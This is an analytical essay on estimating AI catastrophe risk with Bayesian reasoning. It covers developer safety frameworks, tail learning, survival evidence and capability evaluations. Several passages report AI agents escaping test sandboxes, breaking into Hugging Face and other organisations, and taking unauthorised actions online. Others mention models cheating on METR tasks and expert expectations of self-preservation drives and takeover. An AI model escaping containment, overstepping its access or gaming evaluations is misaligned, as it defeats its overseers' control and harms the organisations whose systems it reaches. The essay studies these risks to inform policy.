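These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. The group offers its numbers, including a 40 percent risk under regulation, "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain. Its staff put the proposals together in about a week. Gan sets the central productivity at the value that would make a 12-month pause at the start lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which assumes that the proposal amounts to such a pause. The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a number that Gan fitted to the group's example, and nobody knows whether the productivity of real safety research is above or below that level.

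The derivation still holds with other inputs. Gan reports that the limits stay the same whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because the ceiling falls in step with the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and nothing else changed, a full-speed risk of 25 percent would lower the required productivity from 0.57 to about 0.35. People who are less worried about AI should find the joint promise easier to make.

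Somebody would also have to estimate the hazard every month. The AI Futures Project wants several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, and would take a weighted average of their estimates. It expects companies to press the assessors for low numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Their objection is stronger here than it is for a budget, because a small change in the estimate could decide whether a company has to stop. Even if the estimates were good, the standard would be lax compared with American aviation rules, which the AI Futures Project points out allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

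### OpenAI's capability levels

Developers' own rules mostly base the response on what a model can do, not on an estimate of the hazard. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level, or the more severe Critical level, needs stronger safeguards.

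A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's autonomous activity, and arranged for government agencies to test it.

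The wording became firmer as evidence accumulated. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it did. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed its predecessor and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

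OpenAI had tightened its controls 25 days before this conclusion, when a Critical rating was only a possibility. That is the right order if precautions are a small burden compared with the possible loss, because they are then worth taking long before the evidence would justify the rating. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer takes precautions until it has proof of safety, instead of waiting for proof of danger. The standard needs a numerical threshold to be usable, because hardly anyone can completely rule out a capability in a strong new model, but OpenAI's announcements didn't give one.

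The standard for release was less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also used filters and monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. But it didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. Although it had put the threshold for danger in writing beforehand, the company itself decided at the time how much protection was enough.

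OpenAI followed its framework even when that meant delaying parts of Astra's development and release. But the framework itself has changed. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI originally said it wouldn't release any model with more than a medium risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The Decoder reports that such adjustments must not increase the overall level of risk.

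Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by 18 August 2026. The framework's highest threshold was becoming relevant for the first time just then. Outsiders can't rely on a rule that its author may change at the moment it starts to matter, even if there are good reasons to change it. OpenAI wrote this rule before such models existed, and the revision could make it stricter.

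### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was closer to a binding promise. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under this rule, a developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and it must pause if the evidence is unclear.

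Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, no longer contains that pledge. It relies instead on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports, and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Semafor describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and quotes a board member who didn't want the company to keep "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image is apt because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would later want to be free.

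The new approach shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants a pause, because an unclear result no longer stops training by itself. The reports and reviews are useful only if they persuade the company's leaders. This flexibility has some merit, since a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing by 2026. A policy that can respond in degrees is also closer to the earlier spending rule, in which each piece of evidence changes the budget a little. Anthropic has used the flexibility, revising the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

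Anthropic's stated reasons had little to do with new evidence about danger. Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The promise was easy to make in 2023, when a pause was a remote possibility, and had become hard to keep by the time the company might have had to do so. The argument about competitors is serious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models racing laboratories and finds that when one slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry's risk falls much less than under a common rule. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the promise can't protect against a race if it applies only while nobody else is racing.

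In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety promises. Bayes' rule can show how far an outsider should move in that direction. Suppose somebody was 70 percent confident that developers' pledges were binding, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that a company would drop one if they were and a 60 percent chance if they weren't. Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge should lower that confidence to 28 percent. OpenAI's delays to Astra should raise it somewhat, though they lasted only weeks and the company still released the model.

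Laws could make such promises harder to drop. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But a law that only required each company to follow its own framework would not have preserved Anthropic's pledge, because the company could have changed the framework first. To prevent that, the law itself would have to set the threshold and the response, or give someone outside the company the power to block changes.

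## What do incidents, and quiet years, say about catastrophe?

Any policy that responds to AI incidents depends on a view of what we can learn from them. Almost all incidents so far have been small, while the case for heavy precaution is about losses thousands or millions of times larger. A quiet year changes only the estimate of how often losses occur. A run of ordinary losses can also change the estimate of how large the worst losses will be, but only if ordinary and extreme losses follow the same probability distribution.

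### Learning about the tail from ordinary losses

Suppose that losses follow the Pareto law but nobody knows the tail exponent a. Let the initial belief about a be Gamma(2, 2), which has a mean of 1. For any belief of the form Gamma(n, s), averaging x^(−a) over a gives

P(X > x) = (s/(s + ln x))^n.

The natural logarithm of a million is 13.82, so the chance that the next incident exceeds a million times the threshold is (2/(2 + 13.82))², or 1.6 percent. If the threshold is $10,000 of damage, such an incident would do more than $10 billion of damage.

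To update the belief, we again only add. Each incident adds 1 to the first parameter and the logarithm of its size to the second. Suppose that 20 incidents occur and their logarithms sum to 20, the average total for an exponent of 1. About half of these losses would be less than twice the threshold, and the largest would probably be around thirty times the threshold. The belief becomes Gamma(22, 22). The chance that the next incident exceeds a million thresholds falls by a factor of 725, to (22/35.82)^22, or 0.0022 percent, even though none of the incidents came near that size.

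The central 95 percent range for a has narrowed from between 0.12 and 2.8 to between 0.63 and 1.46, but much uncertainty remains. The lower end still implies an infinite average loss, while the upper end implies an average of about three times the threshold. The chance of an extreme loss is 22 times what it would be if we knew that a was exactly 1. This is an example of tail learning, in which ordinary observations quickly make the extremes improbable but leave much else uncertain.

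Tail learning is consistent with Weitzman's dismal theorem, which holds for any finite amount of data. Without a cap on losses, the average loss in this example stays infinite, because there is still a 53 percent probability that the exponent a is 1 or less. Even thousands of incidents that pointed to an exponent of 3 would leave a tiny probability that it is below 1, which is enough to keep the average infinite. Data quickly shrink the probability in the fat tail but never remove it. If losses are capped at a million thresholds, the 20 incidents lower the average loss from about 18,500 thresholds to 68. With a cap of a billion, they lower it from 8.5 million to about 1,000.

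People learn less when the danger is real. If the true exponent is 0.5, 20 typical incidents lower the estimated chance of an extreme loss only from 1.6 to 0.19 percent, compared with a true chance of 0.1 percent. A single large loss can undo much of the reassurance. After those 20 incidents, one more of ordinary size would lower the estimate by 9 percent, while a loss a thousand times the threshold would multiply it by almost six.

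### Climate policy with learning

*Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) models how learning about the tail affects climate policy. A planner sets the world's greenhouse gas emissions without knowing how strongly feedbacks amplify warming. The planner's best guess for the feedback is 0.65 on the model's scale, which means that doubling the greenhouse gases in the air eventually warms the planet by 2.76 °C. Thin-tailed uncertainty about the feedback again gives warming a fat tail.

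Each year the planner observes the temperature and updates by Bayes' rule. The weather moves the annual average by only about 0.11 °C, so the planner can soon tell whether the feedback could be as high as 0.77, the value that would produce 4.26 °C. If the best guess is correct, the probability of warming above 4.26 °C falls from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent in five years and to 0.02 percent in ten. Estimating the warming to within 5 percent takes about 80 years on average.

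A planner who could never learn would start with emissions 38 percent lower than one who knew the best guess was correct. A planner who expects to learn starts with emissions only 19 percent lower, so learning removes about half of this insurance. Within ten years the difference is less than 4 percent. Kelly and Tan find that learning has a smaller effect when the planner cares more about the future. Emissions then start 47 percent lower without learning and 36 percent lower with it, so learning removes only about a quarter of the insurance.

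*Fat-tailed Uncertainty and the Learning-effect* (Hwang, 2014) supports the same conclusion with theory. The prospect of learning makes the best climate policy less strict, and the effect is larger when the tail is fatter or learning is faster. Part of the reason is that emissions produce information, since a warmer planet reveals more about the climate's sensitivity. Investment in climate science strengthens the effect. Hwang also cites earlier work, including a paper he wrote with Reynès and Tol, that found the best carbon tax often doesn't rise at an accelerating rate as uncertainty grows, because cutting emissions makes the worst outcomes less likely.

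These results partly support both people who want to insure early and people who want to learn first. The planner starts with emissions a fifth lower, which is a substantial precaution, mostly because of the fat tail. But the planner can relax the cuts within a decade if the news is good, so a large initial budget need not be permanent.

### Does tail learning work for AI?

The planner learns quickly because one fixed number governs both this year's temperature and the worst possible warming. Nobody has found such a number for AI. A chatbot inventing a refund policy and a group of agents taking over computer networks may be failures with few causes in common, so a long record of the first kind may be little help in predicting the second.

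The severity example can include this doubt. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that stronger systems follow a separate law, about which today's incidents reveal nothing, so that the original Gamma(2, 2) belief still describes it. The chance that the next incident with a stronger system exceeds a million thresholds is then:

| Ordinary incidents so far | If one law covers all systems | With a 10% chance of a separate law |
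|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.049% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.010% | 0.17% |
| 20 | 0.0022% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.00024% | 0.16% |

Twenty incidents now reduce the risk only to about a tenth, and further incidents barely change it. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that catastrophes follow a separate law. Lowering the probability of that from 10 to 5 percent would halve the risk, while 80 more ordinary incidents would lower it by about 1 percent. A funder in this position should pay for research on whether stronger systems fail in new ways before paying for a better count of familiar failures.

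The difference also matters for the budget. Suppose these percentages were the probability of a catastrophe that cost 120 years' consumption. Under the simple spending rule with k = 0.2, the best budget before any incidents would be 18 percent of a year's income. After 20 ordinary incidents, it would be zero if we were certain that one law covered everything, and about 7 percent if we had 10 percent doubt. The 10 percent is invented, but a record of small incidents justifies spending nothing only if we are very confident that stronger systems will behave like weaker ones.

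Kelly and Tan acknowledge similar limits. Their model has no tipping points or irreversible damage, and it cuts off warming at about 27 °C. They expect learning to remove less of the insurance if the planner can't correct an early mistake. If the true warming is 5 °C, their planner emits too much for about 16 years and makes up for it later with slightly lower emissions, but nobody could make up for a successful AI takeover this way.

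They also point out that a planner can sometimes learn about a sudden shift before it happens. Melting ice caps would speed up warming because ice reflects sunlight, and scientists can estimate that effect now from small changes in ice cover. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence about the process that could make future losses much larger, such as agents escaping from their test environments or working together against their instructions. One such incident could be more informative than many cases of a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

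Catastrophic losses could also follow a different pattern from past incidents even if AI systems get no stronger. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once. Past failures at individual firms don't show how large those combined losses would be.

### The incidents of 2026

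In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, but OpenAI said customer data and the service were unaffected. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta escaped a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems.

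These incidents are much stronger evidence about some claims about AI than about others. They are strongest on whether developers can contain capable agents during tests. Cross also describes a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. If the runs were independent, this result would be about 230,000 times more probable with a failure rate of one in ten than with one in a hundred. But runs that share a model and a set-up tend to fail together. If the 122 runs were equivalent to only about 12 independent ones, with one failure, the factor would be 3.5. The developers' own disclosures add to this evidence, and an overall factor of about 10 seems easy to defend. Someone who gave the higher failure rate a 50 percent chance would then give it 91 percent.

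It is less clear whether the whole industry has this problem. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the three companies' incidents involved the same outside testing firm. Suppose each incident, taken alone, is three times as likely if the problem is general than if it is not. Three independent incidents would then multiply the odds that the problem is general by 27, raising a belief of 20 percent to 87 percent. If the testing firm's mistakes caused all three, the multiplier is closer to 3, and the belief rises only to about 43 percent.

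A lawsuit may weaken that explanation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges at least 80 such incidents. Inc. Russia adds that the suit mentions the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites, and that most of the episodes had not been public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all large developers face such risks. The state's claim is unproven, but if a court confirms the figure and the episodes involved many different set-ups, one testing firm can't be the whole explanation.

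A more worrying claim is that agents like these will cause a catastrophe once they are more capable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but stronger swarm could be capable of taking over the internet, with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The July attack is weaker evidence for this than its drama suggests. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and Inc. Russia describes their task as almost impossible. In its own report, OpenAI blames an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction among several agents. Agents given such a task behind weak barriers might well break out even if they would behave acceptably in ordinary use.

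This limits the Bayes factor. If there was a 30 percent chance of such an attack by now even without any serious danger of catastrophe, the factor can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3, even if the more alarming view made the attack certain. A person who gave that view a probability of 5 percent can defend raising it to about 15 percent, but not to 50. Someone who started at the same probability but thought the attack had only a 5 percent chance on the less alarming view could defend a factor of up to 20, and so a probability of up to 51 percent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the attack was in a safe world, which people should try to settle before the next incident.

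The July attack provides hardly any evidence about the tail exponent, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of its cost in multiples of a threshold. A loss of twice the threshold would favour an exponent of 2 over 0.5 by a factor of 1.4, while a loss of ten times the threshold would favour 0.5 over 2 by a factor of 8. The choice of threshold can therefore change which exponent the same loss favours.

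Some events that people blame on AI provide almost no evidence about its dangers. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations have pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and too little network capacity. Failures like these are about as likely whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so their Bayes factor is close to 1.

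### Counting near misses

The attack on Hugging Face is arguably a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. There may be many more. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. That count alone does not show that the danger per incident is tiny, since that conclusion assumes each incident was a trial that might have ended in catastrophe.

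That conclusion is correct but of little use in estimating the risk for the coming year. Suppose that 80 incidents have passed without a catastrophe, and that we began by treating every probability of an incident becoming a catastrophe as equally likely. The average estimate of that probability is now 1/82, or 1.2 percent. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 80 incidents is 80/161, or about 50 percent. If 20,000 incidents have passed instead, the estimate for each incident falls to about one in 20,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 20,000 is still about 50 percent.

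The 50 percent comes from the prior, which is too pessimistic for most purposes. A prior equivalent to having seen a tenth of a catastrophe gives about 7 percent, again whether there were 80 incidents or 20,000. So a longer list of minor incidents doesn't make next year look safer if next year's list will be just as long. Recording how far each incident went helps, because the analyst can then estimate the tail exponent, as in the severity example.

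More complete records can raise estimates of how often incidents happen while lowering estimates of how large they get. Suppose the public knows of five incidents whose log sizes average 2, so they were typically about seven times the threshold. Starting from Gamma(2, 2), this gives a 0.47 percent chance that the next incident exceeds a million times the threshold. If 75 more incidents then come to light, with log sizes that average 0.5, the known number rises sixteenfold, but the chance of an extreme loss per incident falls below one in 100 million. That chance is too small to be credible, because it assumes that one law covers every future system. If there is a 10 percent chance that stronger systems follow a separate law, the figure is 0.16 percent. The number of incidents then matters a great deal, since 80 incidents with stronger systems would produce 0.13 such losses on average. The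 calculation also assumes that the public record is representative, although developers influence both which incidents happen and which become public.

Trout and colleagues' index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350 percent a year. Over the two years, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. If the chance that an incident turns into a catastrophe stayed the same, the yearly risk of catastrophe also quadrupled. These figures are rough because the incident index combines very different kinds of incident.

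### Survival as evidence

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence when the competing views both imply a low annual risk. If someone thinks annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe should lower the probability they give the higher risk only from 50 to 48 percent.

Some researchers have argued that survival is weaker evidence still, because if a catastrophe had killed everyone, no one would be left to observe it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the part of history that observers can't see, and argue that it makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. They mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they include AI in a list of dangers that people create.

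In their example, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used, a huge eruption has a probability P of happening in a given period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Among histories that contain survivors, the share with an eruption is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as large. Survivors who rely on their own past therefore seem bound to underestimate the danger. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly cause extinction, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

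In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies that this ignores the fact that survival is itself evidence. If eruptions were frequent and usually fatal, humanity would probably not have lasted. If humanity has lived through 11 periods with one eruption, we can compare two values of P, the chance of an eruption in each period. Survival is 281 times more probable if P is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. Given that humanity survived, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is 3.9 times more probable if P is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by a factor of 281/3.9, or 72.

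A coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses would give the same factor. Thomas explains why by imagining a dog that usually barks when it sees heads. If the dog never barks, that suggests there were few heads. But anyone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog. Likewise, once people know how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal shouldn't change their estimate of P.

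The remaining dispute is whether an observer's own existence needs special treatment. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian and a human on Earth have the same facts about eruptions, so they seem to have no reason to reach different estimates. Some theories start from a person who doesn't yet know which of all possible people they are. Learning who they are then favours worlds with fewer people, which can change the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Thomas thinks such a strange starting point should not overrule ordinary reasoning about chances. That seems right, because otherwise even a coin's estimated chance of landing heads could depend on how many people its tosses would eventually bring into existence.

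Thomas's reply means that humanity's long history can again be used as evidence about extinction risk. Homo sapiens has existed for about 200,000 years. He cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall in which surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is one in 100 million a year than if it is one in 14,000. They worried that the result might be biased because a species takes a long time to develop scientists who can study its past. In Thomas's analysis, that requirement doesn't change the result, because humanity still had to survive during that time.

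By the same reasoning, survival is valid evidence about AI risk, but there is very little of it. Suppose that the yearly hazard of an AI catastrophe has been either 10 percent or 1 percent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that we initially thought the two equally likely. Four years of survival would lower the probability of the higher hazard from 50 percent to 41 percent (a Bayes factor of 0.70). If the relevant exposure began only with agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face, it has lasted less than half a year, and the probability would fall only to 49 percent (a Bayes factor of about 0.96).

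## Do capability results show danger?

Serious incidents are rare, but results about what AI systems can do arrive every few weeks. If only very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, its probability by a given date is

P(such systems arrive by then) × P(catastrophe if they arrive).

A capability result mostly changes the estimated probability that advanced AI will arrive. It can also change the estimated danger after arrival, but that takes a separate argument. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 percent. He thought it 65 percent likely that advanced AI agents would exist by then, which implies a risk of about 7.7 percent if they did. News that made their arrival certain would therefore have justified raising his estimate only from 5 percent to about 7.7 percent.

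Carlsmith soon more than doubled his estimate, partly because he reconsidered the 8 percent. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more worried than that figure implied. He could have made this correction without any new capability result.

People who agree on whether advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it would be. The experts in Field's survey fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 35 percent of the experts agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while 51 percent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Suppose two experts both think advanced AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving, but one puts the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 1 percent and the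 other at 30 percent. If both become certain of its arrival after seeing a new model, the first expert's overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 0.6 to 1 percent and the second's from 18 to 30 percent, but they still disagree as much as before about whether AI is controllable.

If advanced AI arrives early, the danger can increase because there is less time for safety research. AI that speeds up capability research may also speed up safety research, which would offset some of the lost time.

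Arrival dates also affect when to spend. If the danger after arrival is 10 percent and a result raises the chance of arrival next year from 20 to 50 percent, next year's risk rises from 2 to 5 percent. The simple spending rule with k = 0.2 then adds 4.6 percent of a year's income to the budget. If the result only brings arrival forward, the risk in later years falls correspondingly, and the funder should mostly move spending earlier.

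### Predictable updating

Carlsmith wrote his essay on this subject soon after the release of GPT-4, when he saw people become much more worried about AI each time a stronger model appeared. If they could have predicted the stronger model, they should already have been worried, because a person's current estimate of the risk has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later.

The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and thinks there is a chance q that their estimate will ever reach 50 percent. Those cases contribute at least q × 50 percent to the average, which has to equal 1 percent, so q can't be more than 2 percent. In general, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their estimate becoming x times as large. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once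 put the risk at one in five million. Somebody with that estimate should give at most a one in 10,000 chance to it ever going above 0.2 percent.

A similar limit applies to a single result. By Bayes' rule,

belief after the result ≤ belief before it / probability given to the result.

A result that somebody thought 80 percent likely can raise the probability they assign to danger by at most a quarter of its previous value, and a result they were sure of can't change it at all.

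Some increases in worry are still predictable. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10 percent chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8 percent. A sign after one mile will tell them if there is no waterfall. They should expect to see no sign and to raise their estimate to 10 percent, even though they will probably survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless can likewise expect to become a little more worried as it approaches. If their estimate jumps to 50 percent, either they have learned something else or their earlier estimate was wrong.

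Readers of the essay raised several objections, including one to Carlsmith's view that evidence should usually move people towards the truth. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year until 2050 and can't happen afterwards, people should become less worried with each year that passes without it, even if it is going to happen in 2049. This objection is right, but it doesn't affect the 1/x limit.

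Another reader doubted that recent progress was so predictable. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, training a model would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people expected progress to stall. The doubling time turned out to be about 6 to 10 months, and extra computing power proved more useful than early research had suggested. People who became more worried when progress continued were therefore responding to new information. This justification weakens as the trend continues, because further progress becomes easier to expect.

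A third objection came from economics. Interest rate forecasts can look predictably wrong for years even when forecasters follow Bayes' rule, because rates depend partly on a slowly changing factor that forecasters have to infer. A run of revisions in one direction therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster reasoned badly.

Carlsmith himself warns against applying the rule mechanically. Someone afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. People also shouldn't keep a new estimate low just to be consistent with an old one that was too low.

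### A trial in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge. This raises the worry that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but a written test can't show what a beginner will manage to do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

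Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI made more partial progress. A higher share of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

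Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results for all the tasks in an analysis that they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. To turn this into Bayes factors, we can treat the logarithm of the uplift as following a normal curve centred on ln 1.4, or 0.34. The interval implies a standard deviation of (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74)/3.92, or 0.32. The probability of the result under each possible true uplift, relative to a true uplift of exactly 1.4, is then:

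| True uplift | Distance from the estimate, in standard deviations | Relative probability of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Twofold | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| Fourfold | 3.26 | 0.005 |

The Bayes factor for no uplift over twofold uplift is only about 1.07, and the unrounded estimate of 1.42 would slightly favor twofold uplift instead. The Bayes factor against fourfold uplift is more than 100. A regulator who started with probabilities of 45 percent for no uplift, 45 percent for twofold and 10 percent for fourfold should end with about 52, 48 and 0.1 percent.

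The trial provides so little evidence about twofold uplift partly because its estimate, 1.4, is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale. If the same trial had produced an estimate of 2, the factor in favour of twofold uplift would have been about 10.

The calculation treats the estimate as if it came entirely from the data, but the model that produced it also included prior assumptions. The factor of 100 also depends on the far end of the normal curve, where the approximation is least reliable. The safer conclusion is only that these models probably didn't give beginners a fourfold advantage on a typical task.

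The result is also old. Most of the trial used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only in the last two weeks. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that today's models are too different for the trial to be evidence about them. The regulator's probability of fourfold uplift from today's models should then fall only from 10 percent to about 3 percent, and the factor against it shrinks from more than 100 to about 3.5. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes more easily and new tools may make the models easier to use.

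Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the core sequence, which implied an uplift of 2.25. They greatly underestimated how hard the work was, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much AI would help. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes the forecast. On the same approximation, this result favours no uplift over an uplift of 2.25 by a factor of only about 3.

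### When the test has no harder tasks

The best-known evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The paper puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes.

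A model's time horizon, the task length at which its odds of success are even, is hard to estimate once the model can do almost everything in the test. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long, and the test includes ten 8-hour tasks and none longer. A model that completes eight of the ten has odds of 4 to 1, so its estimated horizon is 32 hours. A model that completes nine has odds of 9 to 1 and an estimated horizon of 72 hours. One extra success more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are well beyond the longest task in the test.

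In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". It added a warning to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

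Other choices have smaller effects, but they still matter. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 percent. It also estimated that errors in the measured task lengths might inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out any cut from 0 to 60 percent. At a doubling time of four months, a 30 percent cut equals about two months of progress and a 60 percent cut about five.

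METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This roughly matches the earlier trend, in which a horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every four months, would have reached 38 hours by Astra's release in September. The results therefore give people who were already confident of that trend little reason to change their minds, but people who had expected progress to stall should now expect capable systems sooner.

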